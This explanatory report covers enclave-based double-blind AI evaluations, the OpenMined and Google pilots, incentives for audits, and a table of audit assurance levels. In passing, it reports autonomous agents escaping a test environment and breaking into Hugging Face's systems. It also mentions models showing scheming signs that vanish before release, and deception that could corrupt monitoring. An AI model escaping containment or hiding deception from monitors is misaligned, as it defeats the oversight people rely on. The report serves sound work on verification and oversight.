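# Making secure outside verification of AI developers standard practice: the laws, money and institutions required

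## What a secure verification exchange is and what the pilots have shown

In a secure verification exchange, a company that trains AI models (the developer) and an outside checker run an agreed check on secret material and release only the agreed result. The checker may be an auditor, a non-profit evaluator or a government institute, so long as it is independent of the developer. The developer wants to keep its model secret from the checker, which wants to keep its test secret from the developer. In the versions tried so far, both put their secrets into a secure enclave, a hardware-protected area of a computer that keeps its contents encrypted in memory so that even the machine's operator cannot read them.

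Outside checks already happen in a looser form. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that researchers usually give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, while other checks cover a company's safety procedures. In late September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a document promising, among other things, to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. There are no uniform rules for this work, and NPR describes the balance of power between the companies and their evaluators as lopsided.

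Trials have shown that the stricter form can work. OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, rehearsed it in 2024 with Anthropic and the British government's AI institute, using a public model and public questions in place of real secrets. In the summer of 2026, Google let two outside bodies test one of its commercial models this way. Such exchanges are still rare. Whether they become routine depends first on what the technology guarantees, and then on who requires them, pays for them and runs them.

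### Why neither side will show its secrets

A developer guards its model weights most closely. These are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) puts the cost of training the most advanced commercial models on the order of tens of millions of dollars, and adds that companies and governments increasingly treat the security of weights as a matter of national security. Developers have lesser secrets too. The paper cites an estimate that algorithmic improvements halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a rival who learned a model's design would save substantial money. Training data can contain users' private material, or copyrighted work whose use the company may not want to defend in court.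 A description of a model's safeguards would help anyone trying to get around them.

The checker wants to keep its questions secret for mostly the same reasons as any examiner. If the questions get into a model's training data, a good score may show only that the model has seen them before. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the Google pilots, cites evidence of leaked benchmark questions in roughly half of the 31 models that an earlier group examined. It also cites a finding that scores are inflated more when more questions leak and when the model is larger. A company can spoil a test by accident if it logs its traffic and later trains on the logs.

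Some questions are also dangerous in themselves. A test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack may contain material a government would not want to circulate. In October 2026 Scale AI published a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses, built with the US government's AI testing center. Scale's head of policy said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models overfit to widely distributed tests, and that the key was to hold the data out so that no model had ever seen it.

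The method of a test matters as well as its questions. Bucknall and colleagues recall the Volkswagen scandal, in which certain cars carried software that recognised the federal emissions test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and other inputs, and let the emission controls underperform the rest of the time. An AI developer could cheat more simply, because it usually knows when someone is testing its model and controls the model throughout.

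Most outside testing today gives the checker black-box access, meaning it can only send a model inputs and read the outputs. The inputs arrive in plain text through an interface the developer runs, so the developer can in principle read every question and work out what the checker is looking for and in what order. Contracts forbid misuse, and some developers offer certain customers a service that keeps no data. But Bucknall and colleagues could not establish whether outside evaluations use that service, or whether a checker could verify that the developer keeps its word. Test makers are therefore reluctant to run their best tests on commercial models. When OpenAI's o3 model came out, the makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark ran it only on a "semi-private" set and held back the fully private questions.

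The opposite solution is for the developer to give the evaluator the weights, which hardly ever happens. Some evaluators get direct access for high-stakes studies, but Trask and colleagues say that these tend to be people with close ties to the company, such as employees. To their knowledge, no outside evaluator has ever received a frontier model's unencrypted weights to protect a benchmark. Some programmes do bring models that developers volunteer to a protected test. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) describes a new one at the US standards agency, which tests models on blind data in a sequestered environment. This protects the test, but it is not enough for a company that will not let its weights leave its own servers.

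Bucknall and colleagues describe the difficulty in set notation. Let P_M be the information that the developer, as the model's owner, wants to keep private, and R_E the information that the evaluator needs from the developer. Let P_E be the information that the evaluator wants to keep private, and R_M the information that the developer needs from the evaluator. If P_M and R_E overlap, there is a privacy problem. If P_E and R_M overlap as well, there is a mutual privacy problem, where mutual privacy means that neither side learns the other's secrets from the check. The second overlap arises because the developer needs assurance that the evaluator is keeping to the agreed limits and handling sensitive information safely, and the easiest way to get that assurance is to watch the check. The developer doesn't need to read the evaluator's questions, so if it could get the same assurance some other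 way, much of the conflict on that side would disappear.

Hiding the details of a test from the developer has drawn two objections. The first is that it can make the test less effective. After an audit by the group now called METR, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known the details of their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a checker could get most of that benefit from fuller information about the model, without giving up its independence. The second objection is that outsiders can't judge the quality of a hidden test, to which they reply that an accreditation body could vet the checkers. These replies seem good enough for a fixed set of questions, but they are weaker for open-ended probing, where a developer's knowledge of its own model is most useful.

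### What an enclave guarantees

Engineers designed enclaves for a simpler situation, in which a customer rents a computer from a company it does not fully trust. The company could look at the customer's data, or it could run a different program from the one the customer asked for and send back false results. Trask and colleagues call protection against the first "privacy" and protection against the second "veracity". An enclave provides both using secrets inside the chip.

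The manufacturer burns unique numbers into each chip during production. The chip derives a private signing key from these numbers, and the manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public key, so anyone can confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip also creates a new key, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. A technician who removed the memory from the machine could not read the enclave's data.

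Attestation guards against someone swapping the software. It is a signed statement from the hardware that identifies the software an enclave is running. As the machine starts, each layer of software takes a cryptographic fingerprint of the next before passing control to it, and a key rooted in the chip signs the whole chain. The customer checks that the fingerprints match the ones it expects and that the statement is not a recording of an old one, and sends data only if both checks pass. A matching fingerprint shows only that the program has not changed, so the customer also needs reproducible builds to know what the program is. In a reproducible build, the source is public, and anyone who compiles it gets the same file, bit for bit, with the same fingerprint.

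Users still have to take Intel's or AMD's word for the lowest layers, which are closed source and which nobody outside the chip companies can rebuild. The guarantee also fails if the cloud company and the chip maker collude. Users who think that unlikely have good reason for confidence, but those who don't, such as a government dealing with a rival's chips, have much less. Confidential computing, the commercial family of chips and cloud services that provide enclaves, slows the H100 chip used in all the pilots by less than 5 percent, according to NVIDIA's own measurements.

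A double-blind evaluation is harder because two parties who are wary of each other share one machine. The developer must not see the checker's prompts (the questions and instructions sent to the model), and the checker must not see the weights. Trask and colleagues start from an old puzzle about two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without disclosing their bank balances. One millionaire launches an enclave with a short public program that accepts two numbers, reports whose is larger, deletes everything and shuts down. Both millionaires read the program and check the attestation before sending their numbers.

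Unlike the program in the millionaires example, the code used in a verification exchange may contain trade secrets. This applies both to the code a developer must bring to run its model and to any code a checker brings to grade the answers. The parties therefore need a way to approve code they can't fully read. The proposed solution relies on the fact that every program is made up of elementary operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, which are not themselves trade secrets. The developer may black out sensitive lines as long as they use only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. A tool called syft-restrict enforces the list when a party submits its code. The checker can then approve lines it hasn't seen, because they can't send its questions out of the enclave.

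### A double-blind evaluation, step by step

OpenMined's open-source program PySyft manages the submissions and approvals. With it, an evaluation runs as follows.

1. The developer gathers the weights of the model and the code that runs it. The checker gathers its questions and any grading code. They confirm that they want to go ahead.
2. One of the two launches an enclave, perhaps on a commercial cloud, and pays for it. Hosting brings a single privilege, the power to switch the enclave off.
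3. Each party asks the enclave for its attestation and compares the fingerprints with those it expects.
4. If the two sides' programs have to fit together closely, each may upload a mock version of its material, right in format and fake in content, so that the other can write code against it.
5. Each party uploads its real material and its code, with any redactions, over an encrypted connection. Nothing runs yet.
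6. Each party reads the other's code, together with proof that the redacted lines keep to the agreed list, and approves it or refuses.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to one party or to both, as they settled when they submitted it.
8. The enclave shuts down, and its memory key goes with it.

The exchange's security depends more on which code both sides approve than on the encryption. An enclave will run any program they have approved, even one that prints out the secret questions. For this reason, people have to read the code before every new kind of check, and Trask and colleagues now consider code review and legal agreements the main bottleneck, ahead of computing cost.

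### The 2024 rehearsal

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports on the first trial across two organisations, which OpenMined ran in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). The trial used GPT-2, a small public model, in place of Anthropic's own models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset, in place of the institute's confidential tests, so neither side risked exposing confidential material.

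The pilot did use real infrastructure, though. Each organisation ran its own cluster of servers and opened its firewall to the other and to the enclave. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud and combined AMD's encrypted memory with an NVIDIA H100, the first graphics chip to support confidential computing. Services run by Microsoft and NVIDIA verified the attestation. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using mock versions of the model and the data, both organisations reviewed and signed it, and only the researcher received the results.

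With everyone on one call, writing, approving and running the computation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the material into the enclave, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The half hour is better treated as a minimum for a secure evaluation, since the pilot involved no real secrets for lawyers to worry about. The participants also complained of too much technical detail. They wanted something like the lock icon in a web browser, which shows that a connection is secure without making people read certificates.

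The team reported that the researcher could see the model's full architecture. This did no harm with GPT-2, but it would have ruled out most commercial models. Bucknall and colleagues, reviewing the trial in 2025, added that it had only run a benchmark, one of the simpler things a checker might want to do. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges the larger limitation that the trial never protected two organisations' actual secrets, although that had been the aim.

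### The 2026 pilots

The next attempt used a model whose weights were a trade secret, unlike GPT-2's. On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced that outside bodies had evaluated Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without seeing its weights or showing Google their questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents this as a world first for a proprietary, frontier-class model. "Frontier-class" is generous, because *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is now stable and generally available* (Kilpatrick and Gleicher, 2025) had introduced the model a year earlier as the fastest and cheapest of the Gemini 2.5 family, at ten cents per million tokens (word fragments) of input.

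The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) went first. Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the non-profit in January 2026 to promote independent audits of AI companies. AVERI took its questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark of the industry consortium MLCommons. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the benchmark has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones in each language. AVERI used a reserve set of prompts that no model had ever processed. They covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The prompt writers had worked under non-disclosure rules, and MLCommons had not shared the prompts widely even within its own working groups.

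The Singapore AI Safety Institute followed with its own private set of questions, built to test whether the model would produce content harmful in Singapore's context. The method suits government bodies because questions about local ethnic or religious tensions can be more sensitive than those in a general benchmark, and few institutes would want a foreign company to hold a list of such questions.

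In the AVERI run, the enclave was a single virtual machine on Google's cloud, with Intel's memory encryption and one 80-gigabyte H100 chip. Google streamed the weights into the machine, where Google's software served the model through an internal channel. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the responses, which its staff judged. Google didn't see the prompts or responses in either pilot, and neither AVERI nor the Singapore institute saw the weights.

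The public doesn't know what AVERI found. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) says that AVERI gave Google a confidential report, containing qualitative findings and a small set of figures, and that no safety score for the model was released. One contractual obstacle may have been MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines*, which prohibit anyone from publicising AILuminate results other than the official ones, although Trask and colleagues do not mention that rule in their report. The pilots are therefore evidence about a method of testing, but not about the safety of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They also show how much depends on the agreement about who receives the results, since the same enclave would have worked just as well for a score sent straight to a regulator or a newspaper.

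### Where the 2026 design fell short

Trask and colleagues acknowledge gaps between their design and what they ran, the most serious of which concerns the list of permitted operations. To comply with the list, Google would have had to rebuild Flash-Lite from layers available in open-source libraries, which the team judged too large a job. Some proprietary code therefore remained that AVERI could neither read nor restrict to the list. Google told AVERI this, and AVERI accepted it. That was probably reasonable for a pilot, but the exchange is supposed to remove the need to rely on the developer's good faith, and AVERI still had to rely on it for that part of the code.

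The second gap is in the enclave's operating system, which is part of a Google product called Confidential Space. The operating system's source code is open, Google publishes the expected fingerprints, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build requires private signing keys, so nobody else can compile the source and produce the same file. AVERI could confirm that the enclave ran the version Google had published, but could not confirm from the source what that version contained.

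Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report. An enclave protects its users from the cloud operator, but here the cloud operator was also the developer, so AVERI's assurance that Google could not read its questions rested partly on a statement that Google had signed. Nothing suggests that Google abused this position, and in the full design each participant verifies the attestation for itself. The parties could also host the enclave with another cloud company, as the 2024 team did, but the weights would then have to leave the developer's infrastructure. Keeping them there helped make the exchange acceptable to Google.

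The remaining limit is scale, as the pilots don't show whether the method works for the largest models, which worry people most. Flash-Lite fitted on one chip, but models with trillions of parameters need many chips working together, and an exchange for them would require encrypted connections across a whole cluster. Trask and colleagues name this as their next milestone. The 2024 team had already warned that the timing of messages between chips in such a cluster could by itself leak information about the model.

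All thirty people who signed the technical report are from organisations that took part, and half list an affiliation with Google. The report describes no attempt by an outsider to break the arrangement and get at the prompts or the weights. Its account of the design is usefully detailed, enough for experts to criticise, but for now the evidence that the arrangement is secure in practice consists of the participants' word and the hardware's general record.

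### Secret prompts and deeper access

Even if engineers closed all of these gaps, so that nobody could see the test in advance, the checker would still be putting questions to a model and reading the replies. Keeping the questions secret makes the score more trustworthy, but it does not give the checker deeper access, meaning access to anything beyond inputs and outputs, such as weights, the activations inside the model as it works, training data, code or company records. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, an article on AVERI's founding, notes that independent auditors typically get only the public interface and rarely see training data, model code or documentation.

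Many questions require more access than that. To find out the most harm a model could do, a checker needs a version without the safeguards that make it refuse. To tell whether a model is reasoning or recalling, the checker needs to know what was in the training data. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of GPT-4's well-known ability to draw a unicorn in a typesetting language, which is less impressive if the training data contained many such drawings. According to MINT Research, Apollo Research, an evaluator that studies deception by AI models, argued in July 2026 that signs of scheming may appear partway through training and vanish before the model is finished. It said outsiders should therefore examine intermediate versions, training data and the developer's responses to warning signs. Testing only the final model, even with secret prompts, would not reveal signs that had already vanished.

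An enclave could help with some of this. The weights are already inside it, so a checker could in principle submit a program that reads the model's activations and releases only a summary, and the developer could approve that program as it approves any other. The enclave removes the conflict when the checker needs only an answer computed from the secret, such as whether a particular document is in a training set. It does not remove the conflict when the checker is searching the same data for unknown kinds of harmful material, because the investigator has to look around and follow what turns up. Somebody has to see the material for that kind of work, perhaps a trusted intermediary with full sight of the evaluation. This is one of the options that Bucknall and colleagues consider, and the idea behind proposals for a neutral data center between rival states.

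The eight steps also don't establish that the weights a developer uploads to the enclave are those of the product it sells. Bucknall and colleagues note that developers have a motive to submit a well-behaved version and sell a more useful one. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about its contents and, in the longer run, requiring a cryptographic proof that the tested and deployed models are the same. Either would be a modest addition to the procedure.

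Deeper access requires the developer to approve every program that uses the model's weights. As long as evaluations are voluntary, a developer that dislikes the checker's terms can refuse them without consequence.

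## Why working technology has not become standard practice

The technology for secure exchanges may already be good enough for wide use. Harack (2026) wrote in *AI Verification*, an April article on the legal site Lawfare, that the approach OpenMined rehearsed in 2024 "could be applied at scale today". Google's pilots that summer, which protected a real commercial model, support his claim. Yet the exchanges remain rare, partly because the technology is less ready than Harack thinks and partly because of other obstacles.

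### How ready the technology is

Harack's claim is much safer if "at scale" means a large number of checks rather than checks on very large models. Confidential computing is an industry standard, and the newest AI chips increasingly support it. Harack thinks it is probably adequate for commercial models but not for state secrets, because its designers did not build it to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. His colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative are more guarded, writing in a post on their joint research that such verification is possible today "at a limited scale", and only for computations of low sensitivity.

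The size of the most powerful models is the harder problem. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, reports that current confidential computing is typically unsuitable for running these models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory. Two terabytes of weights would fill twenty-five chips like the one that held Flash-Lite in Google's pilots.

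Harack thinks AI users, the industry and leading states could start a verification system with existing technology, but that a fuller one needs a few years of research, engineering and policymaking. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), the study behind his article, states cannot yet verify rules about data center computations but could after five years of serious effort. That estimate assumes the hardest case, in which governments distrust each other and the secrets are as sensitive as military ones, so it is compatible with Harack's optimism about companies.

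Engineering difficulties, then, are still part of the reason outside verification is not standard practice for the largest models. They matter much less for models that fit on one chip, since any developer with a model of that size could repeat Google's exercise.

### The argument from feasibility to policy

The case that working technology will not be enough has four premises about the present situation and one about how companies behave.

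1. The developer bears much of the cost of a check and most of the exposure.
2. Much of the benefit goes to others.
3. With few exceptions, nobody obliges a developer to offer access.
4. Each developer and checker must negotiate their exchange from nothing.
5. A company will usually refuse a voluntary check that costs it more than it gains, however much others would gain.
6. Therefore developers will refuse many checks that are worth doing, even when the technology works.

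If the conclusion is right, exchanges will become standard only when someone changes what developers gain, what they pay or whether they can refuse.

Outside verification takes developers' staff time, and OpenMined credits Google's security, legal and engineering teams with serious work on the pilots. The risk of exposing confidential information is harder to quantify. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October 2026, citing unnamed sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they feared that findings would reveal trade secrets. The companies also reportedly worried that evaluators working on their premises might take information to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full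 text of reports.

An enclave greatly reduces the danger of a leak, but it can't protect a developer from an accurate finding that its product is dangerous. A company with doubts about its own model may fear such a finding more than a leak, and better encryption would not remove that fear.

Developers gain something from outside verification, but the gains to others are wider. Trask and colleagues argue that a double-blind test gives a company a stronger endorsement than it could otherwise obtain, since nobody can suspect that the model saw the questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that businesses and government agencies could rely on a shared audit instead of each investigating a model themselves, and that auditors who work with several companies can spread good practice among them. AVERI, which led that paper, exists to promote audits and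 may overstate their benefits, but it is hard to dispute that many of the benefits go to people other than the developer. For example, if a check prevents someone from using a model in a cyberattack, it protects people who may never have paid the developer anything.

PySyft is funded the way one would expect for a good that most beneficiaries don't pay for. More than 400 people contributed to the software over nearly a decade, and OpenMined pays for the work with grants and donations. It appeals for support from people who believe that secure evaluation should exist as "public infrastructure". However, plenty of early research that later finds customers is also funded this way at first.

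The absence of an obligation was most visible after a serious accident in July 2026, when autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the only external investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report. The incident did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's law on frontier models.

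The investigators, from the non-profits METR and Redwood Research, stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. But Reuters reported that they also acknowledged that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents had influenced their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. Investigators who depend on developers for future access have a reason to soften their criticism, even without a threat.

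### The bottleneck in the pilots

The pilots provide part of the evidence that each developer and outside verifier start from nothing. Trask and colleagues named legal agreements and code review, not computing, as the main bottleneck. In the 2024 rehearsal, computing took only about 4 percent of the time. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes the same difficulty in outside research more generally. Such research typically requires long legal agreements, a secure physical facility or tight limits on the questions researchers may ask. Brundage and colleagues add that developers usually grant access through custom contracts whose terms are rarely public, so other developers and verifiers can't easily copy them.

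The finding about the bottleneck is based on the participants' judgment, and nobody has measured it properly. The 2024 team planned to measure how long each organisation took to collect its internal approvals, which would have been the most useful number, but its report gives no figure. Some team members also built the software, so they have an interest in reporting that it is no longer the obstacle. Their conclusion is still plausible, and the timings from the rehearsal fit it.

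Every organisation in the pilots had volunteered, so the pilots could show only what slows down organisations that already want an exchange. They don't show how many developers would refuse one. A standard contract would help the volunteers a great deal, but it might not persuade other developers to take part.

### A developer's choice in numbers

A small example separates the two problems. All of its figures are illustrative.

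A developer is deciding whether to let an outside checker test if its model can help someone attack a water system. A good result would bring in $1 million in profit from new customers. The check would cost the developer $3 million, made up of $1 million for lawyers, engineers and code reviewers and $2 million in expected losses from exposure, for instance a 2 percent chance of a leak or damaging finding that would cost $100 million. Everyone else would gain $10 million from the faults the check reveals, after paying the checker.

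A check that costs the developer $3 million, gains it $1 million and brings everyone else $10 million in benefits is worth doing, because the total benefit is $11 million. But the developer counts only its own gain and cost, so it expects to lose $2 million and declines. The same thing happens whenever the cost is greater than the developer's gain but less than the total benefit. The cost to society is actually less than $3 million, because that figure includes sales the developer fears losing, some of which would go to competitors with safer models.

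Even if better software and a standard contract removed the entire $1 million of administrative cost, the developer would still lose $1 million by agreeing. If its exposure were only $500,000, the same reform would turn a $500,000 loss into a $500,000 gain, and the developer would agree. Removing the administrative cost therefore persuades the developers who were nearly willing, but the others need a different reason to agree.

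| Arrangement | Developer's result if it accepts | Developer's result if it refuses | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary check | −$2 million | 0 | Refuses |
| Subsidy of $2.5 million | +$0.5 million | 0 | Accepts |
| Purchasing condition on a contract worth $4 million in profit | +$2 million | 0 | Accepts |
| Legal duty with an expected penalty of $5 million | −$2 million | −$5 million | Accepts |

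A subsidy of more than $2 million would persuade the developer to agree to the check, and the public would still gain if it paid less than $10 million. But a developer that suspects its model would fail has more to lose. If it expects exposure to cost $6 million, a $2.5 million subsidy leaves it $3.5 million short. A flat subsidy would therefore fund checks mainly on the models that least need them.

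Under a purchasing condition, a customer such as a health ministry buys only models that have undergone an outside check. The developer in the example accepts because it would now lose the contract if it refused. Brundage and colleagues recommend such conditions for government purchases, with especially strong ones in fields such as health and defence, but concede that some developers don't sell to governments.

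A legal duty can influence those developers too, if they believe the government will enforce it. The $5 million expected penalty in the table is a $20 million fine multiplied by a one in four chance of enforcement. With a one in twenty chance, it falls to $1 million, and a developer that cared only about money would break the law. A duty can also force companies into checks that aren't worth doing. If everyone else gained only $1 million from the check, the total benefit would be $2 million, less than the developer's $3 million cost. Brundage and colleagues accept that direct mandates could burden innovators without a matching gain in safety.

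A duty also applies to a developer's rivals, an advantage the table leaves out. One risk for a developer is being the only company to spend the time or publish the bad news. *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments* (Trager, 2025) describes a related problem. When someone discovers how to make systems safer at every level of performance, competing companies may use the discovery to push performance further and give up some of the added safety. They might hold back if each could verify that the others were doing the same. A company that is the only one to submit to checks gets no such assurance about its rivals.

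### Whether commercial demand will be enough

The best objection to this argument is that the developer's own gain will rise above $1 million. Companies built confidential computing for commercial reasons, without any treaty or safety law requiring it. Customers pay for products they can trust, and Harack expects the usefulness of verification to create "significant incentives" to build it. Web encryption is an encouraging precedent, because it was once a specialist's tool and people now rely on it without thinking about it.

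Recent products support the objection. Meta built enclaves for WhatsApp's AI features so that even Meta could not read the messages being summarised. The security firm Trail of Bits examined the system before launch and found several vulnerabilities that compromised its privacy (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). Meta then patched them, and the audit is public. NCC Group (2025) did a similar review of Google's Private AI Compute, including a relay meant to separate users' identities from their queries. The company Tinfoil (2026) is promoting "verifiable clean rooms" in which an auditor's test would run against a developer's weights.

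This is evidence that demand can fund enclaves, expert attacks on them and sometimes the publication of unflattering findings. Demand should also make the hardware cheaper and the software easier to use, and vendors who want repeat business have good reason to offer standard contracts. It may also fund some checks on the models themselves. *AViD Workshop 2026* gives the example of proving which version of a model is running. Auditors need this proof, and developers want it to detect tampering by their own staff. Anthropic has publicly committed to developing a prototype.

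In each of these cases, though, the company was protecting something that it or its customers already valued. WhatsApp's users want their messages kept private, and Meta would lose some users if it broke that promise. A customer who buys a model to write software has much less reason to pay for a test of whether strangers could use it to make a weapon. Web encryption, like WhatsApp's enclaves, directly benefits users, since it protects their passwords. A website can also adopt encryption without negotiating with an examiner or risking the discovery that its product is dangerous.

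Customer demand also puts no pressure on a developer that has no customers. Brundage and colleagues cite Safe Superintelligence Inc. as a company that does not prioritise selling to businesses, or even releasing its systems. They add that market discipline may be weak in an industry where profits could be years away. Insurers might apply some pressure by charging more to cover unaudited models. But some have begun to exclude AI-related harms from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work better for the everyday risks of using AI than for the deeply uncertain risks of developing the most advanced models.

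Even where customers care, the market for audits may be slow to start. Brundage and colleagues describe adverse selection, in which careful developers pay for safety while careless ones make similar claims more cheaply. An audit lets buyers tell the two apart, but only once buyers know what it means, so the first developer to undergo one may gain little. In the example, if buyers' recognition of the check raised B from $1 million to $4 million, the developer would agree without a subsidy or a law. Temporary support might therefore be enough for checks on qualities buyers care about, such as reliability and the protection of their data. For tests of harm to people other than the buyer and seller, recognition by buyers would add much less to B, and the developer would still have reason to refuse.

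## Deciding what must be checked and how much security each check needs

Anyone who pays for a check, makes it a condition of purchase or writes it into law has to specify what the checker must find out. A law that requires only an "independent audit" leaves that choice to the developer. One company could hire a firm to question its chatbot for three weeks, another could hire lawyers to read its safety policy, and a third could hire hackers to attack its network. All three could truthfully announce an independent audit, and a buyer would learn almost nothing by comparing the announcements.

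A LessWrong post by Buck, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, distinguishes generating facts, such as how often a model answers a dangerous question correctly, from judging what the known facts imply about risk. The two tasks probably require different skills. Assessments also differ in whose secrets need protecting. METR and the UK AI Security Institute keep their questions secret when they test models for dangerous abilities, whereas METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models involved Anthropic's secrets.

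A useful requirement has to specify the claim, the material the checker needs, the harm if that material leaks, and the confidence the result must carry. Greater confidence usually requires giving the checker more material. A leak would then do more harm, so the check needs tighter security, which limits what the checker can do. The claim should be specific enough for the checker to know which version of the model to request and what to compare it with. "Without its safeguards, this model helps a trained biologist no more than a search engine does" meets that standard, while "We tested the model for biological risks" is too vague.

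### Matching the check to a setting

A checker can send questions through the developer's interface and read the answers. It can use an enclave, which computes an agreed result from both sides' secrets. It can send people to a supervised room, where they work on the developer's machines while the developer watches, or embed an evaluator in the company with continuing access to staff and systems. Or the developer can bring the material to a government facility whose staff hold security clearances. Ranking these options from least to most secure makes little sense because they protect different people. For example, a supervised room protects the developer's secrets well but the checker's badly.

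The behaviour of a released model is the easiest thing to check, and the developer's interface is adequate for most of these checks. For some claims, the checker needs a version of the model without the safeguards. The checker usually also needs an account without the ordinary usage limits. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that those limits may leave the checker with too few answers for a sound statistical result. If the questions must stay secret, an enclave is better than the interface, and if a government has classified them, they should probably stay in that government's own facility.

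A leak would do more damage if the model were unreleased. Rivals would like to know what it can do, and a version without safeguards could help a criminal directly. A restricted account on the developer's interface can still be enough for many tests before release if the checker has time. Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. But an interface doesn't help with a model that a developer uses only in-house and never announces, because outsiders don't know to ask for it. An embedded evaluator would be much more likely to notice it.

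For weights and internals, the choice depends on whether the checker knows in advance what to compute. A settled method, such as a detector that checks activations for signs of deception, can run in an enclave. Exploratory research is easier in a supervised room. Developers can also use an interface to share some internal information, such as the probability a model assigns to each possible next word, but researchers have used these probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture.

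Checkers can similarly use an enclave to answer narrow questions about training records and a supervised room for open-ended searches. However, they cannot tell in either setting whether the developer left an entire training run out of the records. To find out, they need an independent account of how much computing power the developer has and what it used that power for.

An enclave is of little use for checking security practices, because the testers are assessing the company's own network, buildings and staff. They have to attack the live systems under agreed rules. Their report lists ways to break in, so the full version should stay on the developer's machines and outsiders should get a summary. A government facility is useful for testing whether the company could withstand a foreign intelligence service, since the testers may need classified knowledge of how such services work.

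Companies record decisions in minutes and emails, but sometimes the only evidence is what people remember, so someone has to read the documents and ask follow-up questions. Evaluators can check past decisions by reading documents in a supervised room and interviewing staff, and an embedded evaluator can watch new decisions as companies make them. Other industries have long experience of giving outsiders controlled access to confidential information. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards such as escorts, temporary accounts that expire automatically, and logs of every file a visitor opens. Companies planning a merger use "clean teams", whose members may see the other firm's secrets but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict.

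### The frontier AI auditing proposal

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a common vocabulary for such requirements. They define a frontier AI audit as verifying a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Independent outsiders must do both, using deep and secure access to non-public information. Testing a public chatbot without that access is therefore not an audit. The definition counts general-purpose systems as "frontier" if they are no more than a year behind the best.

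Four of the eight design principles concern what auditors examine. Auditors should cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. They should also look at the company as a whole, have deep enough access, and keep monitoring as systems change. The other four principles call for a stated level of assurance, independent experts, rigorous methods and clear reports.

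Examining the whole company is the most demanding principle. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to avoid "abstraction errors", in which a correct finding about one part leads to a wrong conclusion about the whole. An auditor might show that a company's flagship product is well controlled without learning about a riskier internal tool. A company might also protect its public interface but leave the storage that holds its weights exposed. A correct finding about the right system can also become outdated if an engineer relaxes a filter the following week.

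The four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, grade how much confidence an audit's findings deserve.

| Level | What the auditor gets | Length and rough cost | What the auditor can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Interface access to several versions, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents and interviews | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between paperwork and practice; anything the company conceals |
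| AAL-2, moderate | A partial view of internals; samples of training logs; safety documents; interviews across the company | Months; $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models and training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Several years; several million dollars a year | Deception that corrupts the monitoring or the hardware |
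| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections, with several independent teams | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

The level measures confidence in the auditor's conclusions, not the company's safety, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are dreadful. The important change from AAL-1 to AAL-2 is that the auditor stops relying mainly on the company's statements and gathers evidence directly, including evidence that the model it tested is the one in use. AAL-4 is for readers, perhaps including rival governments, who assume the company will cheat whenever it can.

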